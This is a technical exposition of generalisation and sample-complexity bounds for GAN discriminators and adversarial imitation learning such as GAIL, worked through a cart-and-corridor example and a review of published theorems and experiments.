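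### From one neuron to a whole network

For discriminators made of a single ReLU neuron, with a weight vector of length 1 (bias included) and inputs of length at most 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the excess distance is at most C/√m + ε, where

C = 4√2 + 4√(log(1/δ)).

At δ = 0.05 this is about 12.6, so reducing the sampling term to 0.1 requires about 16,000 samples. The proof relies on a lemma about passing linear functions through a ReLU. The usual form of the lemma, for absolute values, has an extra factor of 2, which would raise the figure to about 33,000. An error of 0.1 is small enough to be useful, because in the example of the box in the corridor, the single-neuron distance between the expert and the learner that crashed half the time was 0.25.

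C does not depend on the number of inputs, so 16,000 samples are enough whether there are three sensors or 3,000. It does not depend on the number of neurons either. A weighted sum of any number of neurons needs no more samples than a single neuron, as long as the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, because such a sum never matches random labels better than its best single neuron.

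The standard set of 500 state-action pairs described by Chirra and colleagues is still far too small. Even if the pairs were independent, the formula would give a sampling term of 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 gap between the careful expert and the crashing learner.

The same theorem covers other classes of discriminator. The table shows how many samples bring the sampling term down to 0.1 with 95% probability.

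| Discriminators | Sampling term | Samples for 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sums of Gaussian bumps, norm at most 1 | 8.9/√m | 7,900 |
| A single ReLU neuron | 12.6/√m | 16,000 |
| 100,000 parameters between −1 and 1, with L = 1 | About 4 million/√m | 1.6 quadrillion |
| All functions between −1 and 1 | At least 4 | No number is enough |

The third row uses Corollary 3.3, which applies to any class with p bounded parameters. Its sampling term is proportional to p, so the number of samples needed grows as p², whereas in the theorem of Arora and colleagues it grows roughly as p. The difference comes from how the proofs use the diagonal of the box of parameters, which has length 2√p when each parameter lies between −1 and 1. This length multiplies the bound of Zhang and colleagues, but in the grid argument it appears inside a logarithm. For the same 100,000 parameters, with outputs between 0 and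 1, the grid argument needs about 900 million samples.

### Measuring weights instead of counting them

The single-neuron result suggests that the size of the weights matters more than their number. Bartlett and colleagues developed this idea for deep networks. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers gives an upper limit on the slope of a ReLU network. Their spectral complexity is this product times a correction factor:

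R = (Π s_i·ρ_i)·(Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here s_i is the spectral norm of layer i, ρ_i is the steepest slope of its activation function (1 for a ReLU), and b_i is the sum of the lengths of its neurons' incoming weight vectors. One can first subtract a reference matrix from the weights, which makes the measure smaller for networks that stay close to a known starting point. Zhang and colleagues use this result to show that, when the inputs have length about 1, the Rademacher complexity of a discriminator class is at most a multiple of R/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly in the bound, and the width of the layers appears only in a logarithm.

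Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on image classifiers in 2017. They trained AlexNet on a standard image collection, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the excess risk, which is the difference between test error and training error, but the ordinary length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing after the excess risk had levelled off, so they divided it by the margin, which is how far the score of the right class exceeds the others. The neural distance has no such correction because it uses the discriminator's raw output, so any growth in the weights counts in full.

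Ji and Liang measured the weights by the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For inputs of length at most Γ and a ReLU network with d layers, their upper bound on the error in the neural distance is proportional to

Γ·(Π M_i)·√d·(1/√n + 1/√m),

where M_i limits the Frobenius norm of layer i, and n and m are the two sample sizes. It grows only with the square root of the depth, apart from the product of norms.

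We can compare these bounds by applying them all to one discriminator. It takes the cart's three inputs, scaled to length at most 1, and has two hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons, which gives 91,200 weights, ignoring biases. We draw the weights at random and rescale each layer to a spectral norm of 1. Assuming unlimited samples from the learner, the published formulas give roughly the following requirements for an excess distance of at most 0.1 with 95% probability.

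| Bound | What it measures | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ji and Liang | Frobenius norms and depth | 5 million |
| Arora and colleagues, grid argument | Number of weights | 3 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues, from Bartlett and colleagues | Spectral complexity | 10 trillion |
| Zhang and colleagues, Corollary 3.3 | Number of weights, squared | 4 quadrillion |

The rows use different function classes, but each class contains this network. Spectral complexity improves on Corollary 3.3, as Zhang and colleagues say, but for this network it gives a much larger bound than the simpler grid argument. Even in its most favourable case, where each b_i is as small as s_i, it would require about 5 billion samples. All four are valid upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so the smallest is closest to the true number, and the others are too large by a factor of at least several hundred.

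### How much of the looseness can better proofs remove?

A lower bound limits how far anyone can improve these results. Ji and Liang proved that, whatever method someone uses to estimate the neural distance from samples, there are two distributions for which it errs by at least

0.17·Γ·(Π M_i)·max(1/√n, 1/√m)

with probability at least one quarter. This is a minimax result, meaning that it concerns the best possible method on the worst possible pair of distributions. The proof compares one pair of distributions that differ slightly with another pair that are identical. It makes the difference too small to detect reliably from the samples, yet large enough to change the neural distance.

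The upper and lower bounds agree on the rate 1/√n and on the product of the norms. Without further assumptions about the expert, halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations, whatever the estimator. Ji and Liang left open whether the factor of √d is necessary. The bounds differ more in their constants. For three layers with all norms equal to 1, the lower bound at 100 expert samples is 0.017 and the upper bound, at 95% confidence, is 0.85. This is a factor of 50, which corresponds to a factor of 2,500 in samples.

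The bounds are too uncertain for an engineer to use them to decide how many demonstrations to record. If there are fewer samples than a bound requires, the theorem gives no assurance, but the discriminator hasn't necessarily overfitted. The bounds are more useful for predicting what will help. More demonstrations reduce the expert-side error at a known rate. Shrinking the discriminator's weights reduces the error bound in proportion to the product of the layers' weight norms, so halving the weights in each of three layers makes the bound eight times smaller. It also shrinks every distance that the discriminator can measure by the same factor, so rescaling alone gains nothing. Constraints help only if they reduce the discriminator class's ability to fit random labels more than its ability to distinguish good behaviour from bad.

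### Do the bounds describe the discriminators that training finds?

All these theorems use uniform convergence, which means they bound the error for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that this can be the wrong approach for networks trained by gradient descent, because a class may contain functions that generalise very badly but that training may never produce.

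Their first evidence is an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 neurons wide, on training sets of different sizes, using one example per update and stopping when the network classified 99% of the training data correctly by a fixed margin. As the number of examples m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43). The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar bound grew at least as fast as m^0.68, because the product of the spectral norms increased with m, so the guarantees weakened even as the network improved. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with m.

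Restricting the class to the networks that training actually produces can also fail, as in an example constructed by Nagarajan and Kolter. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its class, and many more noise coordinates, which are random. One pass of gradient descent trains a linear classifier. The signal contributes 4 to the score of every input from the positive class. On a training input from that class, the noise contributes about 32 more, because training added that input's own noise to the weights. On a new input the noise contributes almost nothing, so the score is about 4 and the classification is still right.

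If we flip the sign of the noise in every training input, the score becomes 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier gets every input wrong. The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original, so a uniform bound cannot exclude it as unlikely. The bound therefore has to allow for an error of nearly 100%, even though every classifier it covers has a test error close to zero.

They found the same pattern in an actual network with 100,000 hidden neurons, which learned to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified every moved point.

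*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this does not contradict the classical theorems showing that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. Those theorems concern whether a problem is learnable for every distribution, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter consider one algorithm on one distribution.

How far the objection applies to imitation rewards depends on which discriminator output is used as the reward. Suppose the linear classifier is the discriminator, with the expert as the positive class and its score as the logit ℓ. GAIL's reward, ln(1 + e^ℓ), is then about 36 on a recorded expert pair, 4 on a new expert pair and 0.02 on a new pair from the learner. The reward still separates good behaviour from bad, but the training score overstates the expert's true average ninefold, so a bound that indicates a large generalisation gap is right. The same bound would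 be misleading if the output D were the reward, because D is 1.00 on the recorded expert pair and 0.98 on the new one, which leaves almost no gap.

Nagarajan and Kolter describe a related effect, pseudo-overfitting, in which the boundary between the classes is simple but the raw output has large bumps around the training points. They report that deep networks show it only to a limited extent. However, they studied classifiers trained once on a fixed dataset, not discriminators trained on the same few demonstrations for thousands of rounds.

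Uniform convergence also suits the neural distance better than it suits classification error, because the distance is defined by a search over the whole discriminator class. If the learner already matches the expert exactly, the true distance is 0, and the distance measured against the recordings is d_F(μ,μ̂_m), which is the worst-case error that the theorems bound. The objection still applies, but only because training does not complete the search, and a discriminator that gets a few updates per round may never reach the functions that cause the worst error.

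Nagarajan and Kolter also say that their results leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this reservation. Weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs is a constraint of this kind, which keeps the discriminator within a class chosen in advance. The bounds then at least describe the right class, although they may still be numerically useless.

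### Bounds that use more information

PAC-Bayes bounds are meant to take account of the network that training has found. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights, and they grow with the difference between this distribution and one chosen before training. If small changes to the weights barely affect the output, the distribution can be wide and the bound is smaller. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) derived such a bound for classifiers by calculating how much a disturbance to the weights can change the output. But this bound again depends on spectral norms, and it also grew with the training set in the digit experiment. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly empty in their constructed settings too, so this approach does not by itself answer their objection.

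Another approach is to assume more about the data. *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models* (Chakraborty and Bartlett, 2024) proves that, with suitably chosen network sizes, a GAN's expected error in the Wasserstein distance shrinks as n^(−1/d_μ), where n is the number of samples and d_μ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. If an expert's arm movements produce readings from 50 sensors but vary in only five ways, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data, rather than 2^50 times. The paper also shows that this rate is close to the best any method can achieve.

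This guarantee is stronger than one in the neural distance because fewer differences can go undetected when the Wasserstein distance is small. However, it converges more slowly as the sample grows if the intrinsic dimension is above two, and it requires networks whose size suits both the data and the sample. An earlier bound in *Adversarial Networks and Autoencoders* (2019) has one term for the dimension of the data and another for the dimension of the generator's output, because it also accounts for estimating the generator's distribution from samples. The learner's distribution therefore affects that bound, unlike the one in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

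Recent work has mostly refined these methods. *Adaptive Learning of the Latent Space of Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) adapts Arora and colleagues' definition of generalisation, and its error bound still depends on the sizes of the function classes. *A Statistical Learning Perspective on Semi-dual Adversarial Neural Optimal Transport Solvers* (2025) reviews the error bounds for GANs and finds that they generally use Rademacher complexity.

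Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, study the course of training as well as its result. They replace the generator with a probability density that can take any shape, so only the discriminator can protect against memorising. They compare a learner trained on n samples with one trained on the full distribution, and show that the Wasserstein distance between the two grows at most in proportion to t/√n, where t is the training time. A discriminator class with low Rademacher complexity can barely distinguish the sample from the full distribution, so the learner approaches the true distribution first and starts to memorise only later. If training stops in time, the error shrinks as n grows, at a rate whose exponent does not depend on the input dimension. If training continues indefinitely, the learner converges to the recorded samples, even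 though the bounds on the neural distance hold throughout.

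## What can a discriminator that generalises still fail to notice?

Limiting the discriminator class prevents it from memorising the demonstrations, but also from detecting some large differences between the expert and the learner, however much data is available.

### Copying a few of the expert's routes

Suppose the corridor has 20 boxes, one after another, and the expert passes each on the left or the right at random. That gives 2^20 possible routes, about a million. The policy has learned only 3,200 of them, chosen at random, and drives one of these on each run. Suppose for now that the discriminator scores whole runs, and that its input is a vector of 20 numbers, one for each box, scaled to unit length.

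The policy has learned 0.3% of the routes. A route it hasn't learned typically differs from the nearest one it has learned at two or three boxes, which makes the Wasserstein distance between policy and expert about 0.7 or more. But if the discriminators are single ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1, the Rademacher bound puts the expected neural distance at 0.1 or less, so the policy is close to the expert by that measure.

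Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues is the general result. Let μ_m be the empirical distribution of m samples from μ. If m is at least the sample size that their Theorem 3.1 requires for discriminators with p parameters, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p)

d_{F,φ}(μ,μ_m) ≤ ε.

That sample size is p/ε², ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, so a policy with roughly p/ε² different behaviours can come within ε of an expert that has any number of behaviours.

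The earlier theorem applies here too, but μ_m is now everything the policy ever does, rather than the engineer's sample of the expert. A small distance previously meant the sample was representative, but here it lets a poor copy of the expert go undetected. Extra demonstrations would not fix this, because μ and μ_m are both full distributions and there is no sampling error to remove. Arora and colleagues note that the result holds even if the discriminator trains on many more samples from μ, because its capacity is still limited to p parameters. A richer discriminator class could detect more, but it would need more demonstrations to generalise.

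The m behaviours need not include any of the demonstrations. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, stress that this failure differs from memorising the training data, since a generator can be limited to a small set of outputs, none of which are in the training set. Checking whether a policy replays its demonstrations would therefore not reveal this failure.

For a network with 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is ten million, and the constants and the logarithm raise the corollary's requirement to about a billion behaviours. This is only an upper limit on the number needed, and a well-chosen repertoire can be far smaller than a random one. For example, a policy can toss a coin at the start and then pass every box on the left or every box on the right. It passes each box on each side as often as the expert does, so a discriminator that adds up a separate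 score for each box measures a distance of exactly 0. With 24 suitable routes, a policy can also match the expert on every pair of boxes, with each combination of sides appearing a quarter of the time, so a discriminator that adds up scores for pairs measures a distance of 0 too.

GAIL's discriminator scores single state-action pairs, so it has a further blind spot that a larger network would not cure. Suppose the expert keeps to one side for a whole run, while the policy chooses afresh at each box, and both return to the centre line in between. If the state does not record earlier choices, the two have the same occupancy measure. (Matching occupancy measures guarantees matching policies only when both policies depend on nothing but the current state, and this expert remembers which side it chose.)

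For the same reason, a discriminator output that settles at 0.5 is weaker evidence of success than it seems. Arora and colleagues considered generators that can each produce nearly any single point. They proved that a mixture of roughly p/ε² of these generators is in approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that always outputs 0.5, meaning that neither side can gain more than ε by changing. The mixture may still cover very little of the data.

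### A distance of zero and a small distance

The corollary seems to contradict the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues that single neurons are enough to tell any two distributions apart. They call a class F discriminative if d_F(μ,ν) = 0 only when μ and ν are identical. Their condition concerns the linear span of F, which contains every function of the form

w_0 + w_1·f_1 + … + w_n·f_n

with f_1 to f_n in F and any real weights. F is discriminative if functions in this span can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as desired, at all points at once. F itself can be tiny. Single neurons qualify, since their weighted sums can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Limiting the size of a ReLU neuron's weights does no harm, because scaling its weights only scales its output, and the span allows any multiple.

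On a closed, bounded region the condition is also necessary. If the span leaves out some continuous function, a standard theorem of functional analysis lets us place positive and negative mass on the region so that every function in the span averages to zero. The positive and negative parts, each rescaled to a total of one, are then two different distributions that no discriminator in F can separate. For example, if the discriminators are straight lines and the corridor has one box, masses of ¼, −½ and ¼ at offsets −1, 0 and 1 have this property. The positive part describes a driver who passes the box on either side equally often, and the negative part describes one who always hits it.

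The two results are compatible because one concerns a distance of exactly zero and the other a small distance. In the example with 20 boxes, at least one neuron has a different average for the policy than for the expert, so the neural distance is above 0, but it is very small for such a large difference in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the neural distance shrinks towards 0 over a sequence of policies, the policies converge to the expert, in the sense that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. They point out that this does not give a rate of convergence, and that the ratio between a standard distance and the neural distance can be unbounded.

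### How much a small neural distance guarantees

Suppose an engineer cares about some particular quantity g, such as how far the cart stays from the centre line or how often it hits something. The F-variation norm measures how hard it is to build g out of discriminators. It is the smallest total weight that does the job:

‖g‖_{F,1} = inf { |w_1| + … + |w_n| : g = w_0 + w_1·f_1 + … + w_n·f_n, with every f_i in F }.

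The constant w_0 costs nothing, because it has the same average under every distribution. For any such way of writing g,

E_μ[g] − E_ν[g] = Σ w_i·(E_μ[f_i] − E_ν[f_i]).

Since F is even, each bracket lies between −d_F(μ,ν) and d_F(μ,ν). The absolute value of the sum is therefore at most (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)·d_F(μ,ν), and choosing the cheapest way of writing g gives

|E_μ[g] − E_ν[g]| ≤ ‖g‖_{F,1}·d_F(μ,ν).

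In the earlier single-box example, the expert always passes 40 centimetres to one side, the learner hits the box half the time, and the single-neuron distance between them is 0.25. Let g be |x|, the distance from the centre line in units of 40 centimetres. Since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), its total weight is 2, and the inequality limits the gap in |x| to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The actual gap is also 0.5, so the bound is tight in this case.

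The guarantee is much weaker for a quantity that changes abruptly. Suppose a post four centimetres wide replaces the box, and g falls in a straight line from 1 at the middle of the post to 0 at its edges. Writing this peak as a sum of neurons takes a total weight of 80, because its slopes are 20 times as steep as any single neuron allows and it bends at three points. If training brings the neural distance down to 0.01, the average distance from the centre line is within 0.02 of the expert's (less than a centimetre), but the average of g could still differ by as much as 0.8. Since g never exceeds 1, this bound guarantees almost nothing about hitting the post.

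Enlarging F lowers the norm of every g, even when the span stays the same, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of larger networks when one neuron is already discriminative. (When g is the task's true reward, the norm is known as the compatible coefficient.)

Some functions are not in the span at all, but sums of discriminators can approximate them. Suppose a sum with total weight r can come within e(r) of g at every point. Replacing g with that sum changes each of the two averages by at most e(r), so

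|E_μ[g] − E_ν[g]| ≤ 2e(r) + r·d_F(μ,ν).

A larger r reduces the approximation error e(r) but multiplies the neural distance d_F(μ,ν) by a larger factor. If e(r) shrinks as r^(−κ), the best choice of r gives a bound proportional to d_F(μ,ν)^(κ/(κ+1)).

Zhang and colleagues apply this to the bounded Lipschitz distance, the integral probability metric for all functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. On a bounded region it is equivalent to the Wasserstein distance. Approximating such functions with ReLU neurons gets harder as the number of inputs d grows. Up to logarithms, κ is 2/(d+1), so the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most a multiple of d_F(μ,ν)^(2/(d+3)). If the learner is able to match the expert and training is perfect, the neural distance shrinks as m^(−1/2) with m samples, and therefore

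d_BL(μ,ν_m) shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(d+3)).

Halving this bound takes 2^(d+3) times as much data. That is 64 times as much at d = 3, which might be feasible, and about a million times as much at d = 17.

Training directly on the bounded Lipschitz distance would hardly help. Zhang and colleagues find that its error shrinks at a rate of m^(−1/d) with m samples when d is above 2, so halving the error at d = 17 would take about 131,000 times as much data. They attribute the slow rate to the distance itself, which compares the distributions on so many functions.

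### Counting duplicates

The corollary shows that a narrow repertoire can pass, but not that training produces one. Arora and Zhang looked for evidence with a test based on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, then M samples contain a duplicate with probability of about

1 − exp(−M²/(2N)),

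so duplicates become likely once M is around √N. The test draws a batch of images, uses an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs, and has a person check those pairs for duplicates. If batches of size M often contain one, the generator probably has no more than about M² distinct outputs. A poor similarity measure can miss duplicates and make the generator look more varied than it is, but it can't create false ones, because, as *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes, a person has to confirm each duplicate.

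They applied the test to GANs trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN of the time, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. Batches of 640 did 90% of the time. If all faces are equally likely, the formula gives about 115,000 faces from the first result and 89,000 from the second, which agree reasonably well. The closest training photographs were visibly different from the duplicated faces, so the generator was not simply memorising. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, which also trains an encoder from images back to the generator's random input, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates, suggesting about a million faces.

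For another GAN, trained on small pictures of ten kinds of object, the batch size needed to find duplicates varied widely by class. Batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, which suggests that the GAN could produce about 2,500 distinct pictures of each. Aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships required batches of 500.

In *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, the 2018 successor to this study, Arora, Risteski and Zhang kept the conclusion but changed some of the numbers. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, report its batch sizes as 800 for DCGAN and 1,200 for ALI. Doubling the batch size quadruples the estimate, so the estimated number of distinct faces DCGAN can produce rose to about 640,000. That is larger than the training set, whereas the earlier estimate was smaller. The test is therefore better for comparing generators than for estimating how many faces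 a single generator can produce. Arora, Risteski and Zhang also proved that training an encoder does not guarantee variety, even though ALI, which trains one, had the better result.

Arora and Zhang also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator while keeping the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. We would expect proportional growth if generators exploit the weakness in the corollary, where the limit is proportional to p. However, Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude, and a larger discriminator can also affect training in other ways.

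The formula assumes that outputs are equally likely. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, 20 samples will probably contain a duplicate even though the number of different images it can produce is huge. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would be a fault in a generator of faces. It may not be a fault in imitation, because a human expert can have a favourite route that a faithful policy should also favour.

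The natural benchmark for a policy's rate of duplicates is the expert's rate. In the corridor with 20 boxes, the policy with 3,200 routes has an even chance of repeating a route within 67 runs, while the expert's chance is about 0.2%. Counting duplicates therefore reveals a difference that hardly affects the single-neuron distance. The count requires deciding when two runs are the same, which is easy with boxes but harder for continuous movements. The policy can generate as many runs as necessary, but ten demonstrations are too few to show how often the expert repeats a route, unless it strongly favours one.

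### Discriminators designed for a particular learner

The policy with 3,200 fixed routes escapes detection partly because nothing limits what a policy can be. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, observe that a discriminator class does not have to detect every possible failure, only those that the learner's own class G can produce. They call this restricted approximability. In its main form it requires, for every ν in G and up to constant factors,

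W(μ,ν)^α ≤ d_F(μ,ν) ≤ W(μ,ν),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and α is between 1 and 2. The left-hand inequality ensures that a small neural distance implies a small Wasserstein distance, so a learner in G cannot leave out much of the data unnoticed. F can still be small enough to generalise.

If the expert and the learner are both Gaussian, single ReLU neurons are enough, with α = 1. The neural distance can then fall short of the Wasserstein distance by a factor proportional to √d, about 4 at d = 17. A much larger shortfall, like the one with the million routes, cannot occur here because a Gaussian with a limited mean and spread cannot cover only a scattering of points.

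For more complicated learners, Bai and colleagues take G to be the distributions that invertible neural networks produce from Gaussian noise. If p and q are the densities of two such distributions, another network of similar depth can compute ln p − ln q, so they include all these differences in F. The gap that this one discriminator shows is

E_p[ln p − ln q] − E_q[ln p − ln q],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q plus the one from q to p. The neural distance is at least as large. For these distributions the sum of the two divergences in turn limits the square of the Wasserstein distance, so α = 2.

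The table compares how much data it takes to halve each guarantee, ignoring logarithms and assuming perfect training.

| Distance guaranteed | Learner | Discriminators | Factor at d = 3 | Factor at d = 17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural | Any | Single neurons | 4 | 4 |
| Bounded Lipschitz | Any | Single neurons | 64 | About 1 million |
| Wasserstein | Gaussian | Single neurons | 4 | 4 |
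| Wasserstein | Invertible network | Designed for the learner | 16 | 16 |

The factor of 16 does not grow with the dimension d, but the number of samples it multiplies does. Even with every unstated constant set to 1 and the most favourable noise, the formula of Bai and colleagues for invertible networks gives a requirement of about 20 billion samples to reduce the Wasserstein error to 0.1 at d = 17. Their result makes the requirement polynomial in d instead of exponential, but it is still far more than ten demonstrations can provide. They also extend the approach to networks whose output lies on a lower-dimensional surface by adding noise before comparing the distributions. None of their theorems covers occupancy measures, which depend on the environment as well as the policy.

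In small experiments with ordinary networks, they trained GANs to reproduce a circle and a spiral in two dimensions, where samples give a good estimate of the Wasserstein distance. At intervals they measured the neural distance by training a new discriminator from scratch on fresh samples, and this distance closely followed the Wasserstein distance. From this they conjecture that real GANs lack variety because training stops short of the optimum, rather than because the discriminator class is too weak. They add that a separately trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's images from real ones.

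We cannot tell from the duplicate counts which explanation is right, because Arora and Zhang did not check whether a new discriminator could have detected the missing faces. The difference matters to an engineer because a discriminator trained from scratch on the finished policy should reveal the problem if training is at fault, but will miss it if the discriminator class is too weak.

Some restriction on the learner is probably unavoidable. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers generators that act like cryptographic pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Such a generator could use ten coin tosses to choose sides for all 20 boxes, but it would drive only 1,024 of the million routes. A discriminator could list that many routes. For larger sizes, Chen and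 colleagues proved that some ReLU generators with a fixed number of layers produce output that is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator network of polynomial size and slope can detect the difference. The proof assumes that a standard type of pseudorandom generator exists. The result holds even with unlimited data, perfect training and a discriminator much larger than the generator.

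They also built a generator from a well-known candidate pseudorandom generator, and discriminators trained in the usual way failed to distinguish its output from truly random strings. But they constructed this generator by hand, and the theorem gives no reason to think that training a policy would produce one like it.

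## What do the bounds promise about a policy trained on the discriminator's reward?

The theorems so far bound the distance between the learner and the expert, but an engineer would rather know how much worse the learner does the task. For GAIL, Xu and colleagues convert a bound on the distance into a bound on this performance gap, taking state-action pairs as the samples and occupancy measures as the distributions.

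### From a distance to a loss of reward

Let V_E and V_I be the expected discounted totals of the true reward r for the expert and for the imitating policy. Each total is 1/(1−γ) times the average of r under that policy's occupancy measure, so

V_E − V_I = (E_E[r] − E_I[r])/(1−γ).

Nobody has written down r, but suppose it equals a constant plus a weighted sum of discriminators. The compatible coefficient ‖r‖_D, which is the F-variation norm of the true reward, then limits the difference between the two averages to ‖r‖_D times the neural distance. (The subscript D stands for the whole class of discriminators.) Therefore

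V_E − V_I ≤ ‖r‖_D · d_D(ρ_E,ρ_I)/(1−γ).

Suppose the discriminators are single neurons, γ is 0.999, and training has reduced the neural distance to 0.01. If the true reward is minus the cart's distance from the centre line, in units of 40 centimetres, the coefficient is 2 and the learner loses at most 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20. Suppose instead that a cable four centimetres wide lies along the centre line, and the true reward is a penalty that rises from 0 at the cable's edges to 1 at its middle. This penalty has the same shape as the one for hitting the narrow post, so its coefficient is 80 and the learner could lose as much as 800 out of a possible 1,000.

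The step from distance to value needs an even class, meaning one that contains the negative of each of its functions, but Xu and colleagues assume only that the class contains the zero function. Suppose the class contains just the zero function and a measure of closeness to the wall. If the expert keeps to the centre and the learner stays near the wall, closeness is higher for the learner, so the neural distance is 0. Yet if the true reward is minus closeness, the learner's loss can be large even though the reward's coefficient is only 1. Networks with a linear last layer form an even class when the limits on their weights are symmetric. Networks that end in a ReLU do not, so the engineer would have to add their negatives.

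### The terms of the bound

Lemma 2 of Xu and colleagues limits the neural distance when training uses m pairs from the expert and m from the learner, and the discriminators' outputs lie between −Δ and Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

d_D(ρ_E,ρ_I) ≤ Appr + Estm + ε̂.

- Appr, the policy-approximation term, is the smallest neural distance from the recordings that any available policy can reach, measured on samples.
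- Estm, the estimation term, is 2R̂_E + 2R̂_I + 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m). Here R̂_E and R̂_I are the Rademacher complexities of the discriminator class on the expert's pairs and the learner's pairs, defined with 1/m.
- ε̂, the optimisation term, is the amount by which training misses that smallest distance.

Theorem 2 then puts this sum in place of the distance:

V_E − V_I ≤ ‖r‖_D/(1−γ) × (Appr + Estm + ε̂).

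Appr can be above zero even when the policy network can represent the expert exactly, because two samples of the same behaviour differ. Appr and ε̂ together account for the neural distance between the recordings and the learner's sample, so the lemma in effect means that the true distance can exceed this measured distance by at most Estm. However, an engineer can't read the measured distance off the training loss, because the discriminator being trained may give a much smaller gap than the best discriminator in its class would.

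Both results assume that GAIL minimises a plain difference of averages, which is only approximately true because its objective contains a logarithm. They are a closer fit for the Wasserstein variant that Xu and colleagues also tested. For the logarithmic objective with an unrestricted discriminator, their Lemma 1 limits the loss to 2√2·R_max·√JS/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest absolute reward and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. On samples from a continuous space, the divergence usually stays at ln 2. The formula then gives 2.35·R_max/(1−γ), which is more than the learner could lose.

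### Where the bound penalises a simple discriminator

Xu and colleagues give the extreme case of a class that contains only constant functions. Such a class can hardly match random labels, so its Rademacher complexity is close to zero. Its neural distance is zero for every policy, however poor. If the true reward varies, no sum of constants equals it, so the compatible coefficient ‖r‖_D is infinite and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. If the true reward is the same everywhere, the coefficient is 0 and all policies are equally good.

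The coefficient is defined by the total weight on the discriminators needed to represent the reward, although Xu and colleagues describe it as the number of discriminators. One discriminator with weight 80 gives the same coefficient as 80 discriminators with weight 1 each. Rescaling the discriminators still doesn't improve the bound, because the coefficient shrinks by the same factor as the terms in the brackets grow.

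Adding a suitable function to the class can greatly reduce the coefficient. In the cable example, adding the penalty and its negative cuts it from 80 to 1, and raises each of the two Rademacher terms by at most 2/√m, or about 0.04 with 3,000 pairs. Lowering the coefficient by adding general capacity raises those terms much more. However, an engineer who knew the penalty exactly could have used it as the reward without any demonstrations.

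The theorem in Xu, Li and Yu's *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) covers every true reward between −R_max and R_max, whether or not it is a sum of discriminators. It instead requires that sums of discriminators can produce ln(ρ_π/ρ_E) for every available policy π, and the bound depends on the largest total weight needed for any of them. The proof uses total variation, which puts the Rademacher complexity under a square root. That complexity typically shrinks as m^(−1/2), so its square root shrinks as m^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as many demonstrations instead of four.

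### What 3,000 pairs guarantee

In their 2020 experiments, Xu and colleagues gave each learner three expert runs of 1,000 steps, or 3,000 state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05, the last part of Estm, the confidence term, is

12Δ√(log(40)/3,000) = 0.42Δ.

With γ = 0.999, Theorem 2 multiplies this by 1,000 and by the compatible coefficient, giving 420·Δ·‖r‖_D. Suppose the true reward ranges from −1 to 1. A sum of discriminators with total weight ‖r‖_D can vary by at most 2Δ·‖r‖_D, so Δ·‖r‖_D is at least 1. The confidence term is therefore at least 420, while the worst possible loss is 2,000. Reducing the 420 to 20 would take about 1.3 million pairs, or 1,300 runs. The bound also includes terms for the Rademacher complexities, Appr and ε̂, which increase it further.

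Much of the 420 comes from simplifications in the proof. Xu and colleagues derive 12Δ√(log(4/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.32Δ here, and then round it up. If the engineer collects unlimited data from the learner and uses the average Rademacher complexity instead of its value on the sample, McDiarmid's inequality gives a confidence term of 0.045Δ for an even class, which allows a loss of 45.

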